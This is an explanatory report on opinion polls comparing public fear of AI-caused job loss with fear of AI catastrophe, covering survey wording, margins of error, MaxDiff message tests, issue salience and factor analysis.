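YouGov's figures barely changed over a longer period. In June 2025, 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. YouGov (2026) found that 46% did at the start of April 2026.

Polls taken after the warnings differed on whether concern about AI had risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in a survey for *The Economist* from September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar change in Britain after the same week of warnings. Quinnipiac, however, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

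Those findings are compatible, because the warnings may have made the risks of AI seem more serious without changing what people expected from it day to day. News that AI might escape control gives people no particular reason to think worse of the AI that helps them write emails. But none of these questions is about catastrophe, so the answers can't show how much fear of catastrophe rose, if it did.

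### Whether the fear has grown

The best evidence on how many people fear an AI catastrophe is YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, which it has asked in the same words since April 2023. YouGov (2023) asked it again that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the result from late 2024.

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
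| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Fear of extinction fell ten points from April 2023 to late 2024, then rose seven points by June 2025, which only returned it to its November 2023 level. YouGov gives a margin of error of about ±4 points for its June 2025 survey, so the margin for a change between two surveys of that size is nearly ±6. The drop is therefore well beyond chance, and the rise is probably real.

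The high reading in April 2023 came soon after some technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in certain AI research. If publicity about the letter raised concern, the later drop suggests the effect wore off. The effect of the September 2026 warnings could wear off too, although AI is now much more capable.

The most recent results come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise would by itself lift the national figure by about five points. This is good evidence that concern has risen since 2023 among liberals, rather than across the whole public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the September warnings, because the change could have happened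 at any time in those three years.

No pollster seems to have repeated a catastrophe question between October and early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the concern lasted. Ortutay and Sanders reported on October 8 that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that poll's interviews took place in September, and someone could give that answer because of jobs, schools or electricity bills.

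### Why 41% and 73% do not make a trend

No recent poll has repeated a question about this fear. In a survey that ended on March 1, 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% came seven months later, after the warnings, but Quinnipiac asked a different question, so the 32-point difference does not show that fear rose or that September's news raised it.

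The first problem with the chart is that YouGov's March question asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology," which could include nuclear weapons, rather than about AI. That difference may not matter much, though. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will, so the broader wording should raise the figure if it changes it at all. In practice, the 41% is close to the 43% YouGov found for AI in June 2025.

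The difference between "will cause the end" and "could potentially threaten" is much more important. YouGov's results for liberals and conservatives give a rough idea of its effect, because they come from about the same time as Quinnipiac's poll. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, at most 61% of the public was concerned on YouGov's wording, at least 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure. If YouGov's national figure was nearer 50%, which seems more likely, the gap was over 20 points and would account for most of the supposed trend.

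Undecided people widen the gap further. About 14% of YouGov's respondents in March were neither concerned nor unconcerned, compared with only 2% of Quinnipiac's. Excluding them shrinks the gap from 32 points to about 27, with figures of 48% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. People may also answer an interviewer differently from a web form.

Some of the remaining rise is probably real, given what happened in September. But comparing answers to different questions can produce an apparent trend in either direction. For example, comparing YouGov's 46% for AI in April 2023 with its 41% for technology in March 2026 would suggest that Americans were becoming less afraid of extinction.

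## Ranking the two fears among the harms of AI

Ranking the two fears requires surveys in which pollsters asked the same people about both, and there are few of these. Fear of job loss usually ranks higher, but its lead ranges from 37 points to zero, mostly because pollsters ask about catastrophe in different ways.

### The Anthropic Public Record

The largest of these surveys is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic showed them 20 possible harms from AI and asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally and to rate their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

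Anthropic gives a figure for AI "going rogue" only in its chart, not in its text. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports from that chart that a rogue AI destroying civilization came last at 27%, which is 37 points behind job loss.

Job loss also ranked first in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Some state samples were small, with a margin of error as high as ±9.1 points in Wyoming. In a few states, job loss's lead over the second-placed harm may therefore be due to chance, but its lead over rogue AI is very unlikely to be.

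Anthropic set a low threshold for worry, counting everyone who was at least "somewhat worried," so a ranking by strength of worry could look quite different. Suppose the answers score 0 to 4, everyone worried about job loss chose the mildest of the four worried answers, and everyone worried about rogue AI chose the strongest. Job loss would then average 0.64 and rogue AI 1.08, which reverses the order. That is an extreme case, but the order would reverse whenever those worried about rogue AI scored, on average, more than 2.4 times as high as those worried about job loss. A gap that large seems unlikely, though the published totals don't rule it out.

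The list also divides fear of catastrophe among several harms. Someone who expects terrorists to make a virus with AI would say they worry about terrorism, but might not say they worry about rogue AI. Anthropic says that more people worried about terrorism than about AI going rogue (27%), and that most people were "not worried" about any harm outside the top three, so the figure for terrorism must be between 27% and 50%. Some of those people were surely thinking of attacks on an ordinary scale, but the share who feared some kind of catastrophe was probably higher than 27%.

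Anthropic has an interest in the results. It sells AI, chose the 20 harms and the threshold, and ended its report by pointing to its own policy proposals on safety testing and job displacement. It is hard to say which way this would bias the ranking, because an AI company might welcome a finding that few people fear a rogue machine, but Anthropic itself warns of such dangers and wants government to have the power to block dangerous systems. Pollsters with other sponsors also found more worry about jobs than about humanity's future, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's interest explains the ranking.

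### Shorter lists and smaller gaps

One of those pollsters, Ipsos, found in an August 2025 poll for Reuters that 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 58% that it could risk the future of humankind. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67% also said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The 4,446 respondents came from a probability panel, and the margin of error was ±1.5 points.

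Job worry led fear for humanity's future by 13 points in this survey (71% to 58%), compared with 37 points in Anthropic's (64% to 27%). The gaps differ mainly because the catastrophe figures are 31 points apart, while the job figures are only 7 points apart.

The wording explains at least some of the difference. Someone who thinks AI *could* put humanity's future at risk may still not be worried about a rogue AI destroying civilization. Ipsos also described the job loss as permanent, so someone who expected a few bad years and then a recovery could answer that they weren't concerned. Anthropic's flagging step may also matter, because people tend to tick fewer items on a long list than they would agree to one at a time, and they may be more likely to skip a remote danger than a familiar one.

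The 67% is harder to classify. The question was about uncontrollable consequences of AI, which suggests loss of control over AI but could also include mass unemployment. Some respondents probably had jobs in mind.

More people in this poll were concerned about political chaos than about job loss, although readers could easily have thought job loss came first from headlines such as Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs* and The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. Davis was unusual in saying in the headline that it had not. A harm's rank depends on which other harms the pollster included, and Anthropic's list had misinformation and surveillance on it but, as far as its published results show, nothing as broad as political chaos.

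The ratings were closest in a survey of five countries. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They put concern about loss of control at around 60% "in various polls," including their own. By that account, people in these countries were about as likely to be concerned about losing control of AI as about losing jobs to it. Loss of control need not end in disaster, so this is weaker evidence that people were equally worried about job loss and catastrophe.

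A wider survey, in which the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, had similar results. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common concerns, but it gave no percentages for them, so the order of its list is not a ranking. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, so this fear is not confined to Americans or to people who follow the AI industry.

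Even when the same people answer about both fears, their answers are comparable only if the questions match. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covered nine countries, and majorities in most of them expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Only 9% to 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. As in YouGov's American poll, respondents had to choose between AI and other threats only in the question about extinction, so subtracting one figure from the other would greatly exaggerate how much more common worry about jobs is.

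### When a gap is larger than chance

A gap between two answers from one sample needs its own margin of error. Combining the squared margins, as for two separate polls, doesn't work because the same people gave both answers.

To get the right margin, give each person a score: 1 if they worry only about jobs, −1 if they worry only about catastrophe, and 0 if they worry about both or neither. Let b be the share who worry only about jobs and c the share who worry only about catastrophe. The average score is b − c, which is exactly the gap between the two published totals, because people who worry about both add equally to each. The average of the squared scores is b + c, so the variance is b + c − (b − c)². In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of the gap is therefore

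√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n),

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin.

If 50% of a sample of 1,000 people worry about job loss and 46% worry about catastrophe, the margin of error on the four-point gap depends on how many people worry about both.

| Worry about both | Jobs only (b) | Catastrophe only (c) | Neither | Margin for the four-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 6% | 44% | ±2.5 points |
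| 10% | 40% | 36% | 14% | ±5.4 points |

Job worry is ahead in the first row, but the gap in the second could easily be chance. The totals are 50% and 46% in both rows, so a reader who saw only those figures in a newspaper couldn't tell the two cases apart. The formula for separate polls gives a margin of error of ±4.4 points whatever the overlap, which is too large for the first row and too small for the second.

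The margin of error for the gap between two fears depends on how many people hold both, a figure pollsters seldom publish. The totals still limit what it can be. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% feared job loss and 67% feared uncontrollable consequences, so between 38% and 67% must have given both answers. Ipsos also reports that weighting raised the variance by a factor of 1.11. Including that, the margin for the four-point gap is between ±0.6 and ±2.4 points. The gap exceeds its margin of error even in the worst case, as does the 13-point gap between job loss and the risk to humankind.

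If a poll of 1,000 people had the same totals, the margin of error on the gap between the two fears could be as large as ±4.9 points before weighting. An analyst would need to know how many respondents chose both fears to say whether jobs were ahead.

### How MaxDiff forces a choice

Rating questions don't show what people would put first if they had to choose. Asking for a ranking is the simplest way to find out, but few people can put 18 items in a sensible order. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, instead repeatedly shows respondents a few items, in different combinations, and asks them to pick the strongest and the weakest.

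Picking the strongest and weakest of the four items on a screen establishes the order within five of the six possible pairs, because the strongest item beats the other three and the weakest also loses to the two in the middle. Only the order of the middle two stays unknown, and later questions can settle that.

Here is a small invented example with four messages about AI, shown three at a time to one person.

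| Messages shown | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, children, weapons | Jobs | Weapons |
| Jobs, children, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Jobs, weapons, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Children, weapons, extinction | Children | Extinction |

A common way to score a message is to subtract the number of times a person picked it as weakest from the number of times they picked it as strongest, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared three times, so jobs scores (3 − 0)/3, or 1, and children (1 − 0)/3, or 0.33. Weapons scores (0 − 1)/3, or −0.33, and extinction (0 − 3)/3, or −1. The final scores are averages over everyone in the sample. A message would score about zero if people picked at random.

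MaxDiff has a clear advantage over ratings because its results aren't affected by some people's habit of calling everything very serious or others' habit of calling nothing serious. But like any forced choice, it gives only relative scores. In the example, the scores add up to zero, as they would for anyone who answered those four questions, however worried they were.

### Seismic's message test

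The Seismic Foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using MaxDiff. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions about which of four randomly chosen messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, a person saw each message three or four times.

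Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children were also very effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

This is the strongest evidence that people put jobs first when they have to choose, but they were choosing what would move them to act. Someone terrified of extinction may think a petition won't prevent it, but might sign one about layoffs because governments have dealt with layoffs before. Seismic's own focus groups also complicate the result, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

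The results also depend on the particular messages tested. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Because each theme had only three messages, one awkward sentence can pull down the average of any theme, including existential risk. This concern is eased somewhat because Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style.

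The paper's summary slightly overstates its results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics," but the paper later reports that the theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Not all fears of catastrophe came last. Messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which could kill very many people, did better than messages about inequality or mental health. Anthropic likewise found more worry about terrorism than about rogue AI, and in September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found more concern about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so. Misuse outranks loss of control in all these results, though their questions differed somewhat.

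The researchers are campaigners, and two of them work for Seismic, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI. They argue that campaigns should lead with jobs and children instead of extinction, and the test supports that strategy. However, they take extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they were presumably not pleased that it came last. A bigger limitation is that the test took place 11 months before the warnings of September 2026.

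### Why jobs come first

The simplest explanation is that people think job losses are more likely. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only about a quarter of voters think it likely to cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues note that polls find most people consider catastrophe unlikely. Extinction would be far worse than unemployment, but people don't usually decide how worried to be by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If likelihood is the main reason, the gap in worry should shrink among people who think both harms equally likely. A pollster could check this by asking the same people how likely each harm is and how much it worries them.

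Anthropic's explanation, that the most common fears have precedents in earlier technologies, is plausible. But Anthropic proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. Terrorism has plenty of precedent, yet it was not among the five common harms Anthropic listed.

Precedent may work through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google search data as support. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, apart from small peaks such as the one in May 2023, when AI experts issued a public statement on the risk. The researchers warn that search data are volatile. People also search out of curiosity, and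 a news story about a particular family gives them more to look up than a warning about human extinction.

Their next suggestion is personal relevance. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and nearly everyone has had a job or depended on someone who did. The surveys only partly support this. Far more people expect AI to cut jobs in the country than worry about their own, and in Seismic's test the jobs messages did especially well with people aged 65 and over who had adult children. They may well have been thinking of their children's jobs, which would still be personally relevant in a broader sense.

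A study of 16 concerns about AI casts more doubt on the idea that personal relevance decides which harms people fear most. Travis M. reported in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The website Clearer Thinking compiled the list by searching the internet for worries people had expressed, and it included the elimination of jobs. If personal relevance decided the order, job loss should have ranked well above authoritarian control.

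People may also avoid thinking about death. Under terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down the message or cling harder to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a warning that everyone will die sets off this reaction. Their own test gives some reason for doubt, because the messages about children came second and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Those deaths may be easier to think about than one's own, but they are still reminders of death. In addition, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, which suggests that many people don't avoid the subject.

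Their last explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and most people guess far lower, so they may not see how soon AI could become dangerous. But the same mistake would make them underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs. So it may help explain why people aren't more worried about AI in general, but not why one fear comes before the other.

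Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the roles of death avoidance and personal relevance from research on other subjects, and have no direct experimental evidence for either on AI. Anthropic didn't test the role of precedent either. The message test can't distinguish between the explanations, because all of them predict that messages about jobs will do better than messages about extinction. Researchers in Zurich have run experiments with headlines about AI risk, but those tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

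A proper test would vary one factor at a time. Researchers could describe the same job losses to everyone, telling half that earlier machines had done something similar and the other half that nothing like it had ever happened. If the first half worried more, that would show that precedent increases worry. Researchers could test personal relevance by varying whether the losses fall on the participant's own occupation or someone else's.

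### Whether the order has changed since September 2026

No survey since September 2026 appears to show more fear of catastrophe than of job loss when the same people were asked about both in matching words. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival and 70% expecting fewer job opportunities, but these figures don't show that catastrophe has become the greater fear, because they come from different samples six months apart and the first measures concern while the second is a forecast.

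Other autumn polls covered both subjects but don't show which fear ranks higher. CBS News found in September that Americans were concerned about AI taking jobs, but its question about AI models acting on their own didn't specify a catastrophe. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), AP-NORC's poll found concern about jobs in both parties, but its question about human control measured views on policy.

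Fear of catastrophe could overtake fear of job loss, though how likely that is depends on the survey format. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, catastrophe fear would have to rise 13 points more than job worry to match it. Concern about extinction rose by more than that among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but it barely moved among conservatives, and job worry has been rising too. On Anthropic's list, catastrophe fear would have to rise 37 points more than job worry, which would take a very large change in opinion. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly. Because the first wave came before the September warnings, a second wave with the same list and threshold would be a good test of whether the warnings changed the ranking.

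## Weighing both fears against other public problems

Americans rank AI well below prices, health care and war as a public problem. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) found that voters in both parties wanted Congress to make life more affordable and end the war.

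This ranking matters because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, elites and institutions have more influence than the public over policy on low-salience issues. A fear that most people share may therefore have little effect on what governments do.

### How pollsters measure salience

Some pollsters ask people to rate each issue separately. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of the five issues on average. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) similarly reported that 84% of registered voters called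 the economy very important to their vote.

Other pollsters limit how many issues people can pick. The news company Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from a list of 16. Only 4% picked AI for either.

An open question is the hardest test for an issue because respondents must name it themselves rather than choose from a list. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. It has no category for AI, and the nearest is "advancement of computers/technology," which fewer than 0.5% of 1,200 adults named in July 2026. That category reached 1% only once between January and July.

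| What people had to do | Pollster | The economy | Cost of living | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether each issue is among the most important for their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026, as reported by EconoTimes | 85% | 84% | 35% |
| Choose the two biggest issues from a list | Puck, July 2026 | 22% (with jobs) | 45% | 4% |
| Name the most important problem, with no list | Gallup, July 2026 | 11% | 11% | Under 0.5% (all technology) |

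Every issue gets a smaller share when respondents can choose fewer issues, but AI's share falls far more than the economy's. The economy's figure is about two and a half times AI's in the first row and more than 20 times in the last. Some of this difference could reflect a real change in opinion, since the October poll followed the September warnings about AI, but the July polls already differed from each other.

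The way researchers group open-ended answers also affects the results. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted answers together only if they used exactly the same words. "Inflation" came first in every wave of the survey, yet no more than 7.5% of people named it. Exact matching would split worry about AI between "AI," "artificial intelligence" and "robots," while broad categories like Gallup's can count it under another topic.

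Published charts can also omit issues that few people name. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), registered voters named the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The chart shows only issues named by at least 4% of voters, so a missing issue could have been named by 3% or by no one.

### Why a common fear can rank low

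The simplest reason surveys differ on AI's importance is that they let people name different numbers of problems. If every American considered AI the country's fifth most important problem, it would score zero on a question that allowed one or two answers and 100% on a question that allowed five. AP-NORC (2025) let people name five in a December survey about problems for the government to address.

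Few Americans name other potential catastrophes as the country's most important problem, either. In July, Gallup found that 1% of adults named the environment or climate change, 2% named war or fear of war in general, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases and viruses. Yet when YouGov asked about likely causes of human extinction, people chose nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more often than AI. Americans evidently name what is going wrong now, most often poor leadership and government (28%), rather than what could kill the most people.

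Jain similarly argues that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This explanation fits fear of catastrophe better than fear of job loss, since some people have already lost work and blame AI. But even job loss from AI is still mostly a forecast, whereas voters pay for groceries every week.

People may also leave a problem out because they see no way to act on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who was worried about both his job and killer robots, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control where AI was going, according to Fortune. In AP-NORC's September poll, Labow reported, 39% of adults trusted neither political party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to choose a candidate because of it, even if the technology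 frightens them.

### Believing in extinction without ranking AI

The Argument's poll is the best evidence that people can think extinction by AI is likely without considering AI a top issue, because the same registered voters answered both questions. In the poll, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reported that 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two.

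Subtracting 25 from 27 leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. The overlap would be almost the same if the two answers were unrelated (27% of 6%, or 1.6%). About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could hide a somewhat larger difference, but even a 3% overlap would mean that only one in nine of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high.

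This also means that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think it was likely to cause extinction. They must have had other reasons. Job loss is an obvious possibility, as are data centers, children's use of chatbots and fear of a catastrophe they considered unlikely.

Jain writes that many voters think AI could lead to mass unemployment, but the article gives no percentage to compare with the one for extinction, and The Argument reserves its full tables for paying subscribers. Since 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, if half of voters thought mass unemployment likely, at least 44% would hold that view without putting AI in their top two. That gap would be harder to interpret than the one for extinction, because a voter who expects mass unemployment can express it by choosing the economy.

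Seismic's survey suggests that the pattern isn't only American. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that people in its five countries ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems, even though around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. The survey is about a year and a half old, and "the use of AI" is a bland description of something people fear. Someone worried about AI and jobs could also have ranked unemployment highly and AI low, so the result is better evidence of AI's salience as a topic than of the salience of job worry.

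### Equal ratings and unequal priorities

Ratings of government priorities look very different. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults called both human control of AI and the protection of workers highly important for the government. This result does not show that the public wants equal action on the two fears, or that it wants urgent action.

The question was about priorities within the government's approach to AI, so someone who ranks AI twentieth among the country's problems can still believe that human control is the most important part of AI policy. In its next poll, about two weeks later, AP-NORC asked adults about their vote instead, and only 35% counted AI among the most important issues.

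People rated some goals lower than others. According to Fortune, only about half of adults considered promoting technological innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The poll is therefore good evidence that the public cares more about human control and protecting workers than about competing with China.

Separate importance ratings can't show whether people would put protecting workers or human control first. Suppose 80 people in a sample of 100 call both goals highly important and the other 20 call neither so. Each goal gets 80%, whether those 80 people would all pick protecting workers if made to choose or all pick human control. Counting "extremely" and "very" important together could also hide a difference in how important people consider each goal.

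Ratings also don't require people to give anything up. Someone can say they favor protecting workers, for example, without having to accept higher prices. The Quinnipiac University Poll did include a tradeoff in September, and EconoTimes reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. But most people who already want slower development wouldn't see that as a drawback. A harder question would be whether Congress should spend its next month on AI or on health care.

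Some groups also rate most issues as more important than other groups do, as Saad found for Democrats compared with Republicans. If Democrats also give AI a higher rating, this may partly reflect that general tendency, and it wouldn't show that AI ranks higher among their concerns than among Republicans'.

### Job worry inside "the economy"

A voter afraid of losing work to AI can reasonably answer "AI," "jobs" or "the economy." Many lists combine the last two. Puck and YouGov's issue tracker both offer "Jobs and the economy," and YouGov has recoded its older answer "The economy" under that name. Counting only the people who choose AI will therefore miss some of the worry about losing work to it.

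Puck's results leave a wide range for the share of people who were thinking of jobs lost to AI. In July, 22% picked jobs and the economy and 4% picked AI. If all of them had AI job loss in mind, and nobody picked both options, the share would be 26%. If nobody who picked jobs and the economy was thinking of AI, the share would be at most 4%, not counting anyone who picked another issue because of AI.

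Gallup counts unemployment and jobs as a separate category. Only 1% of adults named it in July, and the figure never rose above 3% in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the 11% who answered "economy in general" may also have had jobs in mind. More specific economic answers, such as prices, taxes and wages, added up to about 20%, including one point for jobs. If the people who gave the general answer had the same mix of concerns, about half a point of their 11% was about jobs, which brings the total to around 1.5%. The same calculation for March, the month with the highest result, gives about 5%.

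This is a rough estimate, and people who say "the economy" may think about jobs more than people who say "inflation". But only some of those worried about jobs would have blamed AI. Counting job worry under the economy probably raises its salience by a few points rather than by 20. The estimate may also be out of date, because Pew found in October that concern about people being unable to find work had risen sharply since 2022.

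Some researchers think the overlap is much larger. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, an economy already rigged for the elite in which new technology is used against them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. If so, some of the 45% who picked the cost of living in Puck's survey could also have been worried about AI.

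The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. This shows that many people have the worry when a pollster raises it, but not that they have it in mind when they complain about prices. In Gallup's data, the share naming economic problems rose from 25% in February to 37% in May, then fell to 28% in July. The shares naming prices and fuel rose and fell with it, while the share naming jobs stayed between 1% and 3%.

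Pollsters could settle this cheaply by asking everyone who chooses the economy what they had in mind, or by giving half the sample a list with "jobs lost to AI" as a separate option. If that option took most of its support from "Jobs and the economy," the usual count of AI answers would be much too low.

People who fear an AI catastrophe have fewer other survey answers to choose from than people who worry about AI job loss. A few might choose national security, but most would have to choose AI. The AI total also includes people who chose it because of jobs or data centers. A count of AI answers therefore probably understates the salience of job worry and overstates that of catastrophe fear.

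### Whether AI is moving up the list

AI seems to be becoming more important to the public, but from a very low level. Gizmodo reported on polling in early 2026 that ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, although AI's importance had risen more than that of any other issue. The share of people choosing AI as one of their top two issues has hardly changed. Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) put it at 3%, and the increase to 4% in July could easily be due to chance. Comparisons over longer periods need care because YouGov changed the format of its issue question in June 2025.

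The 35% in AP-NORC's October poll suggests that a good many voters now give AI at least some weight, but it doesn't show which part of AI they had in mind. Some were probably thinking of data centers. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. People can see data centers from the road, which fits Jain's view that visible effects turn an abstract worry into a political one.

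Jain compares the current politics of AI with those of abortion before 2022. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* was already unpopular, but polls didn't reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The Argument's poll may show an early sign of the same pattern with AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that Jain describes as most exposed to AI. Manufacturing is weaker evidence than software, since Americans were worried about factory jobs long before AI.

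If visible harm makes an issue more salient, job loss can become a priority for voters more easily than catastrophe can. Layoffs can come one company at a time, and each one gives more voters a reason to rank the issue higher. Extinction would come without such a gradual buildup, although a serious accident or attack that people survived might also raise voters' concern about catastrophe. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis.

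## Testing whether they are separate fears

Fear of AI job loss and fear of AI catastrophe are probably separate attitudes, though both reflect a good deal of general unease about AI. The evidence is indirect because researchers who study how attitudes relate to each other have seldom asked the same people about both jobs and extinction.

To test whether the fears are separate, an analyst has to look at how answers vary from person to person, because a gap in rank could appear even if there were only one fear. Suppose everyone rated extinction exactly two points below job loss on a ten-point scale. Job loss would rank first by a wide margin, but each person's answer about jobs would perfectly predict their answer about extinction, so both questions could be measuring a single attitude. The Seismic message test, in which messages about jobs beat messages about extinction, has the same limitation.

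The simplest way to test whether fear of AI job loss and fear of AI catastrophe are separate is to count how many people hold both, only one, or neither. Factor analysis shows whether answers about jobs and answers about catastrophe form separate groups. An experiment can raise one fear and check whether the other changes. Checking whether the same demographic groups report both fears is less useful, since women could worry more than men about two unrelated things.

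### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis uses patterns in people's answers to infer the attitudes that might have produced them, since nobody can observe an attitude directly. If one attitude affects several answers, those answers should rise and fall together.

A researcher writes several questions about each suspected fear, asks the same people all of them, and calculates the correlation between every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 means that two answers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together. A computer program then searches for a small number of underlying factors that would produce roughly those correlations. It also estimates how strongly each question reflects each factor, which is called the question's loading on that factor.

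Here is an invented example with two questions about jobs and two about catastrophe.

| | Jobs A | Jobs B | Catastrophe A | Catastrophe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs A | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Jobs B | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Catastrophe A | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Catastrophe B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce this table if each question has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and zero on the other. The correlation between two questions about the same fear is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For questions about different fears, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. The result in the table is 0.32, so the factors correlate at 0.5 (0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32), and the two fears are separate but related. If all the correlations in the table had been 0.64, the factors would have correlated perfectly and there would have been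 only one attitude.

Fears described as "separate factors" can be unrelated or can usually occur together. Some versions of factor analysis assume that factors are unrelated, so it's worth checking whether the researchers allowed them to correlate.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In a common check called parallel analysis, they run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that explain more than the random ones do. Careful researchers then test the result on people whose answers weren't used to find it.

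### What AI anxiety scales leave out

Factor analysis can only find fears that the questionnaire covers, and most questionnaires about AI anxiety leave out extinction. The AI Anxiety Scale, which is still widely used, has 21 questions in four parts. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight questions on learning to use AI, six on job replacement, four on "sociotechnical blindness" and three on configuring AI systems.

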